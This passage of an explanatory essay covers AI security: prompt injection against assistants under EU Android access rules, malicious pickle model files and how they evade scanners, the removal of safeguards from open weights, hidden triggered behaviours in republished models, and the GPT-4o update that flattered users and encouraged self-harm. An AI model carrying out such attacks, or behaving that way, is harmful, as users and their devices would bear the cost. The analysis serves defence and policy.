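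Wolters Kluwer calls this a contradiction and suggests that the Commission may see AI agents as a greater risk than connected devices. Treating them differently makes technical sense. A regulator can judge whether a headphone maker is honest, but even an honest company's assistant can follow instructions in an email it reads, whoever wrote them. Checking the company's reputation doesn't prevent this, so a useful certificate has to cover the assistant's design.

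One of the criteria is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". This will be hard to apply fairly because Meta's results changed so much from one benchmark to another. A design rule would be easier to check, such as a rule that outside text must not determine which actions the assistant takes. But assistants with strict designs complete fewer tasks, and a rule that Gemini itself didn't meet would hold back only its rivals. Access to the restricted features is a hybrid concern in Landis and colleagues' terms, because Google must both build the access and decide who gets it.

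The decision also forbids Google from imposing unnecessary friction on rival assistants. Scott Morton explains that platforms have used warnings and extra permissions to discourage people from choosing competitors. But asking the user for approval is also one of the few defences that work with any model. Google can keep such requests where they are necessary, and the safest way to show that they are necessary is to require them for Gemini too.

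The Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing* reports that Google has appealed the order to the EU's General Court, saying the decision would "weaken vital security protections on Android". Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), written in early November, says Google has also asked the court to suspend some of its duties in the meantime. According to press reports, that request covers only a separate order to share search data. The court had not ruled by early November, so the Android deadlines still stood.

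Apple instead kept its new Siri AI out of the EU. MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* reports Apple's claim that the law would require it to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device". Apple had proposed an intermediary that would give rival assistants safe access to the same functions. The Commission says Apple failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and instead asked for a blanket exemption.

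Gemini already reads messages and acts in apps on European phones, so Google accepts some risk of prompt injection for its own product. To justify keeping rivals out, Google would have to show that their assistants add much more risk. A careless newcomer's assistant could, but another company's might resist attacks better than Gemini does, and Android owners can't benefit from such an assistant while Google reserves the features it would need.

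### Why insecure systems often remain usable

The essay *What can we learn from insecure domains?* questions whether prompt injection makes AI agents unusable. Cryptocurrency is full of scams and servers on the Internet face constant attacks, yet ordinary people use both without losing everything. The essay predicts that agents will likewise remain vulnerable to very simple injections, and that millions of people will still let them spend money.

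One reader replied that such systems work because people have found ways to use them with little chance of loss. Nadia might let her assistant pay her usual electricity supplier but not a company she has never heard of. Banks can also reverse some payments, and many criminals have easier ways to make money than looking for weaknesses in somebody's assistant, though none of this makes the assistant itself more secure.

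The expected loss from attacks depends on three numbers:

expected yearly loss = hostile messages × success rate × loss per success

Suppose Nadia's assistant reads 200 hostile messages a year, 0.5% of them succeed, and a successful attack takes everything the assistant can spend.

| Protection | Success rate | Loss per success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | $5,000 | $5,000 |
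| A model ten times as resistant | 0.05% | $5,000 | $500 |
| A yearly limit of $50 without her approval | 0.5% | $50 | $50 |

With these invented figures, the spending limit helps more than a tenfold improvement in the model, and it doesn't depend on predicting what an attacker will write. This kind of limit works less well for protecting information, because a bank can refund a payment but nobody can undo the disclosure of a bank statement.

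The essay's observation also has limits. People who lost all their money in a cryptocurrency scam have mostly stopped using cryptocurrency, so looking at current users understates the losses. Everyday use also mostly shows the average loss, but fragility includes how widely one attack can spread. Millions of people may use copies of the same model, so an injection that works on Nadia's assistant could work on many others before anyone notices the first theft.

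## Model files, serving software and open weights

The model behind an assistant like Nadia's is also a set of files that somebody has to download, open and run. The largest part is the **weights**, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Numbers alone can't harm a computer, but for years the usual format for storing weights could also hold instructions, and developers routinely open model files made by strangers.

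### How opening a model file can run a program

Most AI developers work in the programming language Python, whose built-in format for saving data is called pickle. It can store almost any object in a program, which made it convenient for models. A pickle file is a list of small instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out when somebody opens the file. To rebuild a table of weights, for example:

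1. One instruction fetches a function by name from Python's libraries.
2. The next few supply its inputs, such as the size of the table.
3. Another runs the function on those inputs and keeps the result.

An attacker can write a file that fetches `os.system`, which passes commands to the operating system, and gives it a command that copies the user's passwords to another machine. Python follows the same three steps and runs the command with all the permissions of whoever opened the file, before the model has answered any questions. As with the Melissa virus, most people who open the file think of it as data.

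This danger has been publicly known since 2011, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). On Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, researchers have since found pickle models that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control of the user's computer.

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file starts with a list of the name, shape and position of each table of weights, and the rest is numbers. A table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, at two bytes per number, must take up exactly 2,000,000 bytes, so a program can check the list before loading anything. The format has no instruction for fetching or running a function. The program that reads the file could still contain an error, but it has far less to interpret.

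Safetensors is good evidence against premise 4, because it lets people exchange weights with anyone in a format that doesn't carry hostile code. But it does less than pickle. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) points out that safetensors can't store a model's architecture (the plan of the calculations that use the weights) or the state of an unfinished training run. Developers may also need pickle so that older software can read their files.

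In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in about 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports them in only 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Newer models seem to rely on pickle much less, but the two figures don't measure a fall in overall use because the earlier one covers repositories of every age. Old pickle files remain available, and developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle version beside it.

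### PyTorch changes its default

PyTorch, the main software for building models, uses pickle to save and load them. In 2022 its developers added a safe loading mode that allows only a short list of functions needed to rebuild tables of weights. Programmers had to turn it on until version 2.6, which made it the default. PyTorch described the change as an important security improvement that breaks backward compatibility. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the November 2024 notice announcing it, the developer mikaylagawarecki cited a report that an intern at ByteDance had attacked training runs by putting exploits into saved models.

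| What the file contains | What happens under the new default |
|---|---|
| Plain tables of weights | It loads as before |
| Some other kinds of data, such as arrays from the NumPy library | It fails until the programmer approves the functions it needs |
| A whole model saved as a Python object | It fails unless the programmer turns the safe mode off |

Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), the safe mode would refuse at least one model. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. The maintainers of Flair, a library for analysing text, responded by turning the safe mode off inside their own loading function. Flair users may therefore lose the protection without changing the setting themselves.

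The safe mode also had a flaw, which became public in April 2025 as CVE-2025-32434. PyTorch's loading function accepted files in another format, TorchScript, and passed them to a separate loader that the safe mode did not restrict. An attacker could therefore run code even when the programmer had turned the safe mode on. Version 2.6 had already fixed the flaw, but earlier versions remained vulnerable.

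Some PyTorch users could not easily upgrade. In the forum thread *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a user describes copying ten changes from version 2.6 into version 2.1.2 and getting a series of errors. The reply was that the version was too old for this to make sense, and that the flaw mattered only to people who load untrusted models, which they shouldn't do anyway. That advice is reasonable for a company that opens only its own files, but it doesn't help people who download models from strangers, who most need a safe mode.

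Kellas and colleagues propose a less rigid restriction called PickleBall. It examines each library's source code, identifies the functions that library's models need, and blocks everything else. This is close to Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of least privilege. In a test, PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models but loaded only 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. An attacker could still look for a harmful combination of permitted functions.

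### Looking for malicious files

Hugging Face also scans pickle files and labels them. Qin and colleagues found results for 8,859 files in their sample of popular new repositories. The scanner had labelled 5,840 safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 unsafe. When Qin and colleagues compared scanners, they counted those 21 as harmless.

This doesn't show that malicious models are rare across the site, because hostile files may sit in repositories that few people download, or disappear before anyone counts them. Kellas and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the rate of malicious uploads rose fivefold in a year. When most files are harmless, even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 25.1% of 706 harmless files. At that rate, if a company checked 10,000 files and one was malicious,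 its staff would have to investigate about 2,500 false alarms to find it, and they would probably start ignoring the warnings.

Scanners can also miss real attacks. PyTorch and similar software can find a pickle file inside several kinds of archive, and a scanner that checks fewer kinds will miss files in the others. None of the three scanners that Qin and colleagues tested could process files hidden this way. There was a similar mismatch between Android's two app parsers.

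Qin and colleagues also found a new way to hide a dangerous function from scanners. A pickle file can refer to a function by a number, which Python looks up in a table. An attacker's file can first change the table so that a number leads to `os.system`, and a scanner that searches for dangerous names may then find none. Of the three scanners, PickleScan flagged every such file, one missed them all, and one could not process them.

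Qin and colleagues' scanner, Ditto, follows the instructions step by step without carrying out the dangerous ones, then assesses what each function is for. In their tests, it caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. At that rate, the company's 2,500 false alarms would fall to about 70. Qin and colleagues built the test collection themselves, and attackers have not yet had time to adapt to Ditto.

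### Running the author's own code

A repository that stores its weights in safetensors can still run code on a user's computer. Researchers who invent a new architecture need to distribute the program that uses the weights, because existing software can't run the model. Hugging Face's library for loading models will download and run that program if the user sets an option called `trust_remote_code`. DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, came with such code.

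*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of Hugging Face's 2,107,935 repositories, or 1.74%. The researchers traced 128,487 Python files across five model-sharing sites, kept the 67,009 that could run when somebody loads a model, and searched those for known signs of weakness.

The results depended heavily on the tool. Bandit flagged 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but 78% of its findings concerned a minor habit in how programmers check for errors. Semgrep flagged 4.6%, and most of the weaknesses it classified were unsafe ways of loading data, including pickle. These figures measure careless code rather than malware. The scanners that Hugging Face relies on reported nothing in the code that runs when a model is loaded, but they are designed mainly to inspect saved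 models, so this is weak evidence that the code is safe.

An attacker could copy a popular model, add hostile code and publish the result as an improved version, or take over a trusted author's account. Users can protect themselves against later changes by requesting one exact version of a repository, but they still have to trust the site that delivers the files. Hugging Face, one such site, disclosed an intrusion into its systems in July 2026.

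### One flaw in six projects

Companies that offer a model to many users run it with serving software, which receives requests and divides the work among machines. In 2024, the company Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack received messages from other machines through a convenient function that opened each one with pickle. Llama Stack didn't check who had sent the messages, so anyone who could connect to the server this way could run code on it.

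Oligo then found nearly the same code in other projects. The Hacker News (2025) covered its full report that November.

| Software | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data |
| vLLM | Made a newer component without the flaw the default |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check that the sender has a secret key |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with another data format |
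| SGLang | Incomplete fix |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | No fix |

Programmers had copied code from one project to the next. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with a comment saying it was adapted from vLLM. A company could therefore switch from one maker's software to another's and keep the same flaw. Users lacked the protection of diverse code, and a single fix wasn't enough because each project had to repair its own copy.

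Oligo sells a product that detects this kind of attack, so it has an incentive to make the danger look large. It found thousands of exposed connections of the relevant type on the Internet but says only that some clearly belonged to working AI servers. The Hacker News gives two severity scores for the flaw in Llama Stack, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. The repairs are clearer evidence. Meta and Modular removed the ability to run code from a channel that only needed to carry data, and their servers could still exchange the same messages, so the flexibility had been of little use there.

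Open-source AI software also faces sabotage. Defense One's *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (2026) reports a warning from Amazon that attackers build a record of useful contributions before adding malicious code, as Jia Tan did with XZ. Amazon sells a scanner for such code. Some hostile code runs only when a user's prompt contains a typing error, so ordinary testing is unlikely to trigger it. AI coding tools make it easier to produce the harmless work that earns trust.

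### What owners can do with open weights

Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can study the model from the inside, train it further on their own data, and run it on a computer with no outside connection. Hugging Face argues that organisations with sensitive data should generally not send it to an outside AI provider, and that their security staff can examine and adapt an open system themselves. Independent researchers were able to study DeepSeek-R1 in ways that would require the owner's permission if the model were closed.

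In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive published a statement supporting open weights, and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others signed it. Defense One points out that Amazon and Microsoft now make money by hosting other companies' models, so a wide choice of models benefits them. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. Its chief executive said he opposed an outright ban on open weights but wanted mandatory safety tests for all models.

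The same flexibility lets people remove a model's safeguards. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain that developers often place a filter around a model to block dangerous requests and answers. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the filter out. Developers also train models to refuse such requests, but further training can undo this. According to *TamperBench* (2026), training on a few harmful examples can be enough, and training for an innocent purpose can also weaken a model's refusals. People have published thousands of text models with the safeguards trained away. Modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

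Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model fits premise 1 only partly, because the premise concerns changes that harm the user, and a person who removes them from their own copy usually wants to harm somebody else. The premise fits better when an attacker adds a hidden behaviour to a popular model and republishes it. Someone who downloads the model may notice nothing wrong until a particular phrase triggers the behaviour. Unlike the malicious code in a pickle attack, the behaviour can be hidden in the weights themselves, so Safetensors does not prevent it.

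Developers also can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. If the same problem appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month, the company could publish a better version but could not make anyone install it. Anderson's symmetry model assumes that defenders repair each flaw as soon as somebody finds it, but they can't repair copies they don't control.

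### Safeguards that are harder to remove

Some researchers try to build safeguards that survive further training, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this approach on biological information that could help with weapons as well as medicine, and reports that models trained on the filtered data resisted a larger amount of hostile training than earlier studies had tried.

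Casper and colleagues describe mixed results elsewhere. Another team's filter had little effect on gpt-oss. Filtering seems to work better for a whole field of technical knowledge than for a tendency such as refusing harmful requests. Filtering is especially difficult in computer security, because someone who repairs software needs much of the same knowledge as an attacker. An overly broad filter also removes harmless documents, which may make the model worse at legitimate work.

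Even a good filter can't stop an owner from supplying the missing material later. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this harder. That may still be useful, because far fewer people will remove a safeguard if it takes a specialist several weeks instead of an amateur one afternoon. But the specialist can then publish the altered model for anyone to download.

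Safety tests can miss this risk because developers often run them only on the original model. TamperBench retrains models and alters them internally before testing them again. This gives a more realistic picture of what people can do with a published file, though it covers only the methods its designers included.

### When one company runs the model for everyone

A closed model usually stays on its owner's computers, and customers reach it through an **API**, an interface that accepts their requests and returns answers. The owner can keep the filters on, watch for misuse, block abusive accounts and repair the model for everyone at once. This control also makes every customer depend on one company.

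| Event | Open weights | Closed model behind an API |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a way past the safeguards | The developer can offer a new version, but old copies remain | The owner can change the model for everyone |
| A new version behaves badly | It affects only people who install it | It can affect every customer at once |
| The company closes or has an outage | Existing copies keep working | The service stops |
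| A user wants to keep the old version | They can keep it indefinitely | They need the owner's permission |

OpenAI's central control over GPT-4o let it withdraw the bad update, but had also let it deliver that update in the first place. The option to keep an old version is a form of backward compatibility and has the usual drawback. A hospital may have good reason to stay with the version it tested, but that version may be easier to attack through prompt injection than the latest one.

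A closed model becomes more like an open-weight one when the company lets customers retrain it through an API. TamperBench notes that attackers can disguise harmful training examples to get them past the company's checks. If the company notices the tampering, it can still withdraw the altered model.

### What it would take to keep weights secret

A closed model keeps these advantages only if nobody steals it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, interviewed about 30 experts and described five levels of protection for weights. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the leading state hacking groups, and level 5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. To reach these levels, a laboratory would have to give up much of what makes computers convenient.

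| | Level 4 | Further restrictions at level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Hardware limits how much data can leave | A completely isolated network, except for copies in use by customers |
| Equipment | No unnecessary Wi-Fi parts, cameras or speakers, and no usable USB ports | Hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier |
| Software | Only approved programs | Programs written in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier |
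| Staff | No phones or laptops near the weights | Supervision for everyone who enters |
| Repairs | Preventing leaks comes before other goals | No outside devices on the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault |

The limit on outgoing data would slow theft of the weights, but it would also restrict how many answers a site could send. RAND suggests, as an example, that no more than 5% of the weights' size should leave a protected site each year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes. If an average answer takes 2,000 bytes, the site could send 25 million answers a year, or about 68,000 a day. A thief would need 20 years to copy the whole model through that connection. But a popular service would need many such sites, each with another copy of the weights to guard.

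Researchers would lose familiar tools as well. RAND notes that even at level 3, much of the popular software for finding faults in models and studying how they work would break the rules, because it gives users full access to the weights. Researchers who needed that access would have to work on an isolated network, which RAND would limit to 50 people. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says some developers still keep weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, which falls far short of these rules.

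The experts disagreed about whether the sacrifice would be worthwhile. Some thought that level 3 would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants, including laboratories, chip suppliers and national security leaders, are working on a plan and a standard for it. Some of the requirements have to be part of a data centre's design before construction, so laboratories that want this protection by 2028 or 2029 would need to start now.

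Protecting the weights would also leave other secrets exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) considers the methods that developers use to improve their models. An employee could remember some of these methods and give them away in a short conversation, which a limit on outgoing data can't prevent.

RAND's exception for copies in use by customers is large, because a completely isolated model can't answer anyone outside the building. RAND recommends developing special hardware that would hold the weights and release only the model's answers. That hardware still needed research in 2024, so a laboratory selling access to its model had to keep at least one copy connected to the outside world.
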